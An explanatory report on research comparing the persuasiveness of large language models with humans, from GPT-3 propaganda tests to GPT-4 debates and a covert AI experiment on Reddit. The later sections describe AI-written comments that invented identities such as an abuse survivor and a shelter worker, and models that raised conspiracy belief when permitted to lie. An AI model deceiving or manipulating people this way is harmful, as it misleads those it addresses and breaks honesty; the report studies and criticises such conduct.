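# How persuasive large language models are compared with humans

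## How persuasion is measured, and the first tests with GPT-3 (2021–2023)

A large language model is a computer program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write articles, hold conversations and make arguments on request. Since 2021, researchers have run experiments to measure how far text from these models changes what people believe or support, and whether it does so more or less than text by human writers. The answer varies considerably with the model, the format (a text to read or a conversation) and the humans used for comparison. Health agencies, charities, advertisers and political campaigns all spend money on persuasion, and so do governments that run covert propaganda, which is the source of much of the concern.

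### The basic experiment

Most of these studies are survey experiments. Researchers recruit several hundred or several thousand people online and ask how much each person agrees with a claim, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assign each person to a group at random. One group reads a model's argument for the claim, another reads a person's argument for it, and a control group reads something neutral or nothing. Everyone then rates the claim again. Because the groups are random, any difference between their final ratings, beyond random noise, comes from the texts. In this report, "attitude change" means that difference.

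Studies include a control group because people rarely give the same answer twice, and some shift their answers towards what they think the researchers want. In a 2024 experiment, the AI company Anthropic showed its control group arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, to measure how much ratings change without persuasion. Some researchers skip the first rating. Random assignment still keeps the comparison fair, but the estimate is noisier.

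Take an invented example. Nine hundred people rate the claim that city buses should be free, in three groups of 300.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Number who agree afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text (control) | 50 | 51 | 120 of 300 |
| Text by a person | 50 | 54 | 141 of 300 |
| Text by a model | 50 | 55 | 150 of 300 |

The control group moved by 1 point without any argument, so the person's text had an effect of 3 points and the model's text an effect of 4, a gap of 1 point. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, then runs from about −1.4 to 3.4. This range includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant difference.

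They would not have shown that the two texts are equally persuasive. The same interval includes a gap of 3.4 points, at which the model's text would be more than twice as effective as the person's. To show that the texts are nearly equal, researchers have to decide beforehand what gap is too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit within that margin. With a margin of 1 point either way, this example would need about 1,700 people per group, and the measured gap would also have to be almost exactly zero.

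### Points, odds and ratings

Researchers usually measure persuasion in percentage points, where one point is one point on the 0–100 agreement scale. They also use the term for changes in the share of people who agree. In the example, the model's text raised average agreement by 4 points over the control, but it raised the share of people who agree by 10 points, from 40% to 50%. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which measure each one uses.

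An odds ratio also starts from the share who agree. In the control group, 120 people agree and 180 don't, which gives odds of 0.67. Among the model's readers, 150 agree and 150 don't, which gives odds of 1. Dividing 1 by 0.67 gives an odds ratio of 1.5. The number of people who agree is 25% higher, but readers of news reports often take an odds ratio of 1.5 to mean that it is 50% higher.

Hedges' g lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If final scores in the bus example have a standard deviation of 25, the 1-point gap between model and human gives a g of 0.04, which is tiny. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) used this measure to pool the three early studies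 below with four later ones.

Researchers can also ask readers how convincing a text seemed, instead of measuring how much they agree with its claim. This is simpler because it needs no control group. Texts that readers like often persuade better, but Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes.

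### Vaccine messages, propaganda and policy appeals

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first model to go through such tests. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it to write short messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the disease had a name, which led to errors such as a message praising a nonexistent "CAIV-19" nasal spray. Across three ways of prompting the model, 22 of 92 messages were accurate, relevant and persuasive enough to use without edits. The researchers picked ten of these to represent the model at its best and compared them with ten messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

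Each of 852 online workers read one message, with no source given, and rated it. GPT-3's messages scored higher than the CDC's on perceived effectiveness and argument strength, and their readers expressed more positive attitudes towards vaccination. Karinshak and colleagues had predicted that the CDC's messages would do better. The differences were small. Among unvaccinated readers, average perceived effectiveness was 2.98 out of 5 for GPT-3 and 2.73 for the CDC; among vaccinated readers, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.77 and 3.73.

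The comparison favoured GPT-3, even though the human messages were professionally written CDC posts. People had discarded most of GPT-3's output beforehand. Each side also had only ten messages, so a few dull CDC posts could account for much of the gap. The study had no control group that read no messages, so it is unknown whether either set made anyone more inclined to get vaccinated.

A follow-up with 1,496 people added source labels. GPT-3's messages averaged 3.61 for effectiveness without a label and 3.28 when the label named AI as the source. However, the AI label may lower ratings without making messages less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a later study of political messages, measured persuasion itself and found that labels did not reduce it.

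Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured agreement directly. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words, each on a different topic, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda pieces as models of style, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults rated their agreement with the main claims of four articles they had not read, as a control. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated their agreement with those claims.

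Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% after a GPT-3 article and 47.4% after the original propaganda. The human-written propaganda therefore led by 3.9 percentage points. The effects were probably so large partly because of the kind of claim tested. For example, few readers can have had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall before they read an article saying it had.

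Goldstein and colleagues then worked out how much a little human help would add to the articles' persuasiveness. People wrote better prompts and selected among the articles, but did not rewrite them.

- Discarding the two GPT-3 articles out of 18 that failed to make the intended point raised agreement to 45.6%, no longer significantly below the original propaganda.
- Cleaning up the example articles and stating the claim plainly in the prompt gave 46.4%, also not significantly different.
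- Combining the edited prompts with the best of the three articles on each topic gave 52.7%, above the original.

The last figure may be too high. The researchers picked the best articles using the same survey answers they used to score them, so luck will have helped some articles to win. A real propagandist would have to guess which articles were most persuasive. The edited prompts also contained the statement that respondents later rated, an advantage the Russian and Iranian authors did not have. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. They also measured credibility and writing style, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals on both. But that was a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, and its typos suggested authors who were not native English speakers.

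Bai and colleagues, who ran their experiments in November and December 2022, used the cleanest design of the three. They measured support for a policy on a 0–100 scale before and after reading, and gave the control group a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. The human-written messages came from ordinary online workers who already favoured the policy. These workers followed the same instructions as the model, and the most persuasive author received a $100 bonus. The model and the workers each supplied 50 messages per topic, so a few bad messages had less effect on the results.

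In the first experiment, 1,203 people read about a ban on smoking in public places. GPT-3's messages raised support by 3.62 points over the control, and the human messages raised it by 3.36. The second experiment, with 2,016 people, used the slightly newer GPT-3.5 and a much more polarized issue, a ban on assault weapons. The effect was 1.81 points for GPT-3.5's messages and 2.35 for the human messages. A third experiment, without human writers, found an effect of 3.15 points across four other policies.

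Neither comparison between GPT-3 and humans was significant, and the usual summary is that GPT-3 was "as persuasive as humans". For the smoking ban, the gap was 0.26 points, with an interval from −1.60 to 2.12. The human effect was 3.36 points, so GPT-3 could have been anywhere from about half as persuasive as the workers to about 60% more persuasive. Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. These favoured "no difference" by more than 20 to 1 in both experiments. This is evidence against a large gap, though the ratio depends on how large a gap the rival hypothesis allows for.

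In Bai and colleagues' study, about 94% of the people who read the model's gun-control messages thought a human had written them. Readers still described the writers of the model's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human writers as more inclined to tell stories. Bai and colleagues also had people choose the most promising of five model-written messages. The chosen messages did better than random ones by 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88, so the benefit of human selection was modest at best. This is another reason to doubt that a propagandist could reach Goldstein and colleagues' 52.7% by reading messages and picking the best ones.

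All three studies used single messages, from about 50 words for the vaccine texts to just under 300 for the longest policy appeals. Readers could not object or ask questions, and the writers could not adjust to them. The researchers measured the effects right after people read the messages, so nobody knows how long they lasted. No study compared the model with people chosen for their skill at persuasion. The CDC's staff came closest, but they were writing public notices and social media posts and were not rewarded for persuading individual readers. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that experts might well write stronger appeals than the models of the time.

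### The forecast of superhuman persuasion

Goldstein and colleagues expected larger models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. They also thought that producing many articles cheaply would matter as much as quality, since one operator could put out the same message in many different wordings. *Generative propaganda*, a later study of a state-backed disinformation site, gives the second expectation some support. It found that AI tools helped increase the number and range of the site's articles.

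The best-known forecast went much further. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion" well before it was "superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). In the evidence published by then, models writing short texts were roughly as persuasive as crowd workers.

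Altman did not define "superhuman", and researchers have used the word loosely. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) counts a study as showing superhuman persuasiveness if at least one model in it beat the human comparator. In April 2023, Karinshak and colleagues published a study in which ten hand-picked GPT-3 messages outscored ten CDC posts. That result would probably qualify under the survey's rule, yet six months later Altman described superhuman persuasion as still to come.

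In chess, "superhuman" means that the program beats the world champion. An equivalent test of persuasion needs humans with proven skill, time to prepare and a reason to try hard, and both sides must pursue the same outcome under the same rules. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this standard. Its human persuaders ranged from random laypeople to winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters, with prizes of up to £1,000. The study estimated the effects of individual persuaders as well as group averages, because an average can hide one person who is more persuasive than the AI. It also tested an AI limited to human typing speed and message length, to separate the effect of arguing better than people from that of producing more argument in the same time.

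## Larger models and live debates (2024)

By 2024, OpenAI had replaced GPT-3 with GPT-4, which wrote far better. The GPT-3 experiments could not show whether better models would be more persuasive, or how a model would fare against a person who could argue back.

### Successive generations of Claude

In April 2024, Anthropic tested five of its Claude models. Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus belonged to its larger, more capable class, and Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku to a smaller, cheaper one. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side of each topic, 56 in all. Three people per claim then wrote arguments of about 250 words, and the most persuasive author received a bonus. The models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts:

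- make a compelling case to someone who is undecided, sceptical or opposed
- write as an expert in persuasion, mixing logic, emotion and appeals to credibility
- rely on logical reasoning
- be as convincing as possible, with permission to invent facts, statistics and sources.

The study had 3,832 participants. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. In both classes of model, newer models changed ratings more than older ones. Human-written arguments raised ratings the most on average, but the difference between them and Claude 3 Opus's arguments was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

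The prompt that allowed invented facts worked best overall, and emotional and rhetorical language worked less well than logic and evidence. This complicates the comparison with humans. Each model's score was an average over the four prompts, so Claude 3 Opus might have scored higher with its best prompt alone. However, that prompt gave it permission to lie, which Anthropic did not give the human writers.

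Only three people rated each argument, so one unusual reader could change its score a lot, though averages over 56 claims are more reliable. Anthropic also acknowledged that its writers were not experts in persuasion. Its control group barely changed its views, but that group read arguments against plain facts, which hardly anyone would stop believing. On less familiar topics, participants' wish to please the researchers could have raised ratings more. That would inflate the scores of both models and humans, so it should not affect their ranking much.

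Anthropic also tried using models instead of people to judge the arguments, which would make such studies much cheaper. The models' scores did not match human ratings well.

### Model size

Anthropic described its result as a scaling trend, in which models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable. But between generations, developers change the training text and the post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers) as well as the size.

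Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of model size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, first released in 2024 as *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They took 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and gave them all the same post-training on 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, and assumed that each had 300 billion parameters.

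Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten US policy issues, 720 in total. In April and May 2024, each of 25,982 US adults gave their view on one of the issues on a 0–100 scale. Most had just read a message by a model, about 5% had read one by a person, and a control group had read nothing. The estimated effect of a message by a model of average size among the 24 (37.9 billion parameters) was 5.77 points.

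Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of size:

effect = a + b × log10(size)

If size is in billions of parameters, a is the effect of a model with 1 billion parameters, because log10(1) is 0. Each tenfold increase in size adds 1 to the logarithm and therefore b to the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate implies that b is about 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.3.

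| Parameters | log10(size in billions) | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | a |
| 10 billion | 1 | a + 2.9 points |
| 100 billion | 2 | a + 5.8 points |
| 1 trillion | 3 | a + 8.7 points |

Each extra point of persuasion requires a model about 2.2 times as large. Increasing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, the same gain as increasing it from 100 billion to 1 trillion, which takes 100 times as many extra parameters.

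Individual models did not follow the curve exactly. It predicts a gap of almost 5 points between models with 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, yet neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Qwen may be unusually persuasive for its size, or the true curve may flatten sooner. The human baseline was ten messages, one per issue, that researchers had written for an earlier study and found to be persuasive. No model did significantly better.

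A logarithmic curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. In an unplanned analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve, which levels off, fit slightly better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, compared with 2.9 points on the logarithmic curve. The evidence for the S-shaped curve is weak, because when the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 with the S-shaped curve and 1.47 with the logarithmic one. A ceiling on how persuasive single messages can be is therefore much less certain than diminishing returns to model size.

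Much of the larger models' advantage seems to come from basic competence. The researchers gave each message one point for being in readable English, one for keeping to the topic and one for arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the link between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability and the amount of moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored the full 3 points, so larger models could not score higher.

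In the 2024 version, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that competence "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, but in the published version they wrote only that it may. The weaker wording is right, because the competence score could be a proxy for something else that improves with size, such as knowledge of the issue.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's trend. If a new model generation is several times larger than the last, the logarithmic curve predicts a small improvement. Anthropic's model generations also differed in their training, which Hackenburg and colleagues held constant.

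It is unclear how much training contributed. In a pilot with 2,325 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared four kinds of post-training on the same 7-billion-parameter model and found no significant differences. But all four taught the model to follow instructions in general, and none aimed at persuasion. Later experiments with dialogues did train models to persuade.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested persuasion in live debates, where people could argue back. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 900 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics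 ranged from whether the US penny should stay in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions, and were divided into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them tended to be. The 2 × 2 × 3 design had 12 combinations, with 50 debates in each.

Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, and then learned which side they had been randomly assigned to argue. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, they also told it to use the data to choose arguments likely to convince that person.

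The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. It uses the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | Share of unequal pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 54.9% |
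| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 45.7% |

Only the first row differs significantly from the human baseline. GPT-4 without personal data may have been somewhat better than the humans or slightly worse. Humans gained nothing measurable from having personal data, but they had little time to use it because they had to read it during a timed debate.

The 81.2% and the 64.4% express the same result. An 81.2% increase in the odds means an odds ratio of 1.812, or odds of 1.812 to 1 in favour of GPT-4. Dividing 1.812 by 2.812, the sum of both sides of the odds, converts this to a share of 64.4%. If debates against personalized GPT-4 are paired with debates against a human, and pairs in which both opponents were equally persuasive are excluded, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the remaining pairs. Chance would give 50%. The confidence interval for this share runs from about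 56% to 72%.

Neither number means that GPT-4 persuaded 81% or 64% more people, though Gizmodo reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". If 30 out of 100 people ended up agreeing with a human opponent, an odds ratio of 1.812 would mean about 44 out of 100 agreeing with GPT-4, an increase of nearly half. The size of the increase depends on the starting figure.

On the 1–5 scale, personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans averaged 0.36 points (interval 0.12 to 0.60). Some of this advantage reflects the human persuaders' poor results. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants on average moved away from their opponent and towards the side they had been arguing. People often talk themselves into a position by defending it, and a persuader in a debate has to overcome this, whereas someone who only reads a message or answers a chatbot's questions has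 no assigned side to defend.

One objection is that the human debaters often had to defend views they did not hold. Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only opponents who agreed with their assigned side, and personalized GPT-4 was still more persuasive. The estimated increase in the odds was 122.8%, but the smaller sample gave a wide interval, from 6.2% to 367.3%. The humans were also ordinary online workers typing under time limits. Salvi and colleagues suggested that future studies include competitive debaters and political campaigners.

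Participants recognized GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. Perhaps they found it easier to concede to a machine, or perhaps good arguments led them to think their opponent was an AI. Adjusting for these guesses only reduced the 81.2% figure to 70.2%, so the guesses explain little of the result.

How GPT-4 used the personal data is also unclear. Its writing style was much the same with and without the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which points it raised. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data directly tests whether personalization helped it. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), which is weaker evidence than the comparison with humans.

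Some articles quote slightly different figures, 820 participants and 81.7%, which come from an earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). Salvi and colleagues released it before they had finished the debates in which humans received personal data.

### Fitting messages to the reader

Other studies of personalization disagree with one another. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than ChatGPT's non-personalized messages. The four studies comprised seven smaller ones averaging about 255 people each, so the individual results are fairly imprecise. The studies also compared ChatGPT's messages only with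 each other, so they provide no evidence on whether ChatGPT persuades better than people.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave participants' demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote each person a tailored message on a political issue. The messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than generic ones. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than age or party, which would explain why Matz and colleagues did find a benefit. It would not explain why GPT-4 did well in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where it had similar data to Hackenburg and Margetts' study.

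A live exchange might make personal data more useful, because a model can adapt its replies to the person. However, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial US political issues. The benefit in Salvi and colleagues' study was only narrowly significant, so it may also be partly due to chance. Researchers later measured the effect of personalization more precisely in much larger dialogue experiments.

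### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The largest change in belief from this period came from a study without human persuaders. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Over three rounds of conversation, it answered with evidence chosen to address each person's beliefs. The control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations about conspiracies reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level, so a rating of 80 out of 100 would fall to about 64.

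The effect was still there two months later, though only the first of the two experiments included that follow-up. The effect also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories the AI had not discussed fell as well.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, attached an expression of concern to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The reduction was still about 20% and still lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that experiments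 with students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the result twice. The errors therefore do not seem to have affected the main finding.

No human held the same conversations, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 Turbo was better at reducing conspiracy beliefs than a well-informed person with the same time and evidence. A person would struggle to recall so many relevant facts so quickly, but might earn more trust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought the AI was human, so the effect does not depend on people trusting a machine to be neutral.

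An AI also doesn't have to be right to be persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

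## The covert Reddit experiment and the dispute over its ethics (2024–2025)

Participants in the studies described so far knew they were taking part in research, which can change how people read and answer. To avoid this, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling anyone there. r/ChangeMyView is a debate forum on Reddit with almost 4 million users, and volunteer moderators enforce its rules.

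Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a mark called a delta to comments that lead them to reconsider. Deltas come from people who had a real view and chose to announce that it had changed, but they don't measure how much it changed or for how long.

### The method and the delta rates

The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Their system handled each new post in six steps:

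1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balanced by topic and readability.
3. In the personalized condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
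4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament and picked a winner.
6. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, from a distribution centred on 15 minutes.

A member of the team also reviewed each comment for harmful content.

In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also saw the guesses about the poster. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community-aligned" condition used only a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

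| Commenter | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 6.7 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 6.2 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 3.3 |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | 1 |

The researchers summarized this as "three to six times" the human rate.

The personalized and generic conditions did not differ detectably. If each group had about 160 posts, the interval around the 1.2-point gap runs from roughly −7 to +9.5 points, so personal data may have helped a good deal or done some harm. The benefit of personal data was only narrowly significant in Salvi and colleagues' live debates, and this experiment does little to settle whether personal data helps.

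More surprisingly, training a model on successful human comments roughly halved its success. Perhaps the forum's usual style is less persuasive than the models' own. But the community-aligned replies also came from one model instead of three, so the judge had less variety to choose from. By the same rough calculation, the gap with the generic condition is also only just statistically significant.

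### How far the comparison with humans holds

The system commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the other 583 had since disappeared from the forum. Users who delete their posts may be less willing to award deltas, in which case excluding those posts would raise the AI's delta rate. The researchers did not state whether they also excluded human comments on posts that had disappeared.

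The rates in the table imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. On the pessimistic assumption that the deleted posts produced none, the AI's overall rate would be 6.6%, or 2.4 times the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%, though these totals may include follow-up replies, which the researchers' human baseline did not count separately. The AI still leads in both calculations, but by less than half the headline figure.

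The human baseline is a bigger problem, because the researchers randomized posts between the three AI conditions but not between AI and people. The baseline includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even those who wrote one hasty sentence or replied after the poster had lost interest. The AI replied to nearly every post that passed the filter, usually early. The researchers reported that the AI's lead remained after they adjusted for response time, but gave no figures for this check.

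Another model also chose each AI comment as the best of 16 drafts, whereas few people on a forum write 16 replies and post one. The comparison is fair as a test of what an automated system can do, since a propagandist could use the same method. But the result does not show how persuasive a typical reply from GPT-4o or Claude would have been.

The researchers made a tougher comparison with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalized AI had a higher delta rate than 99.4% of these users and 98.2% of the "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The generic AI beat 98.7% of users and 96.5% of experts, and the community-aligned AI beat 88.9% and 75.4%. This comparison excluded casual visitors, so they cannot explain the results. However, the experts were answering different posts in an earlier period. Some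 users may also have been getting help from AI, as The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) notes.

The AI could also lie about who it was. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a domestic violence shelter worker and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter.

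In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the comments, and found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked by hand. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of abuse, in 42.9% of the comments. It referred to an identity of the person it was answering or of some other group in 46.1%. It cited outside sources such as laws or research in 74.8%, and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human comments contained no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare AI and human comments in the same threads.

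The AI could invent a relevant experience for every post, while an honest human debater has only their own experiences to draw on. Nobody knows how many deltas this earned, because the released archive does not identify each comment's condition and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities did better. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a system free to choose among drafts and lie about itself could outperform most of the forum's users, but poor evidence of how many times better it would do.

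The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments, and warned that bots could blend into online communities. But Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts from other users within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

### From ethics review to withdrawal

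In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted a project on AI and political polarization to a faculty ethics committee. Only one of its four studies, the one on Reddit, involved chatbots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the recommendation about rules, since the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. Yet they wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study.

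The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. It told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students were working on the project at the time, and that the researchers were responsible for it (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

On 17 March 2025, after collecting their data, the researchers told the moderators what they had done and asked to inform the forum. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish. The two sides argued for more than a month, during which the moderators filed a complaint with the university. An ethics commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It said that it had no power to block publication, and that blocking it would be disproportionate because the study gave important insights and the risks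 were minimal.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Their post included a note from the researchers, who apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but maintained that the study was justified. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit also banned the accounts used in the experiment.

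Within days, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also said the ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The researchers later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a scholar at the university, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

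When Swissinfo asked Zurich's data protection commissioner about the case, she had not opened a formal investigation and did not know whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced an outcome since.

### The arguments about consent

The researchers argued that AI persuasion was too important to study only in artificial settings. Propagandists would not announce themselves, they said, so an experiment on people who had agreed to take part could not show how people react to them. They also considered the risk to users low, because they reviewed every comment and people on the forum had asked to hear opposing arguments. The university's commission accepted that the findings were valuable and the risks minimal. Even Logan MacGregor, a moderator who told The Washington Post that he felt violated, thought the researchers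 were well-meaning and right to worry about AI.

Many specialists in research ethics disagreed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado rejected the description "low risk". She argued that the researchers had manipulated people through deception and that the reaction on the forum was itself evidence of harm. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Carissa Véliz, an ethics professor at Oxford, who considered it unjustified to deceive people who had not consented.

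Neither side held that researchers must always ask for consent. US federal rules, for example, let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and participants learn the relevant facts afterwards where appropriate (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, 2025). Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, gave similar conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) and added that participants should be able to withdraw their data.

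The experiment did badly on the first condition. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably ruled out the low-risk category, since people do not share traumatic events in everyday life, though she acknowledged that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it. The researchers' own review was a weak safeguard. They said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder describes one that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

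The profiling raised a separate problem because the researchers guessed traits such as ethnicity and politics from old posts that people had written for other purposes. In the prompt for this step, the researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about privacy. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalization without seeking a new ethics review.

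The argument that consent would have spoiled the experiment is stronger, but it applies only to individual users and does not explain why the researchers acted without the moderators' knowledge. Hurst compared the moderators to the head of a school, whose permission researchers need before studying the pupils. The moderators said they would have refused, which may be why the researchers did not ask them. If they had agreed, they could have warned the forum that some comments over the coming months would be AI-written, without revealing which.

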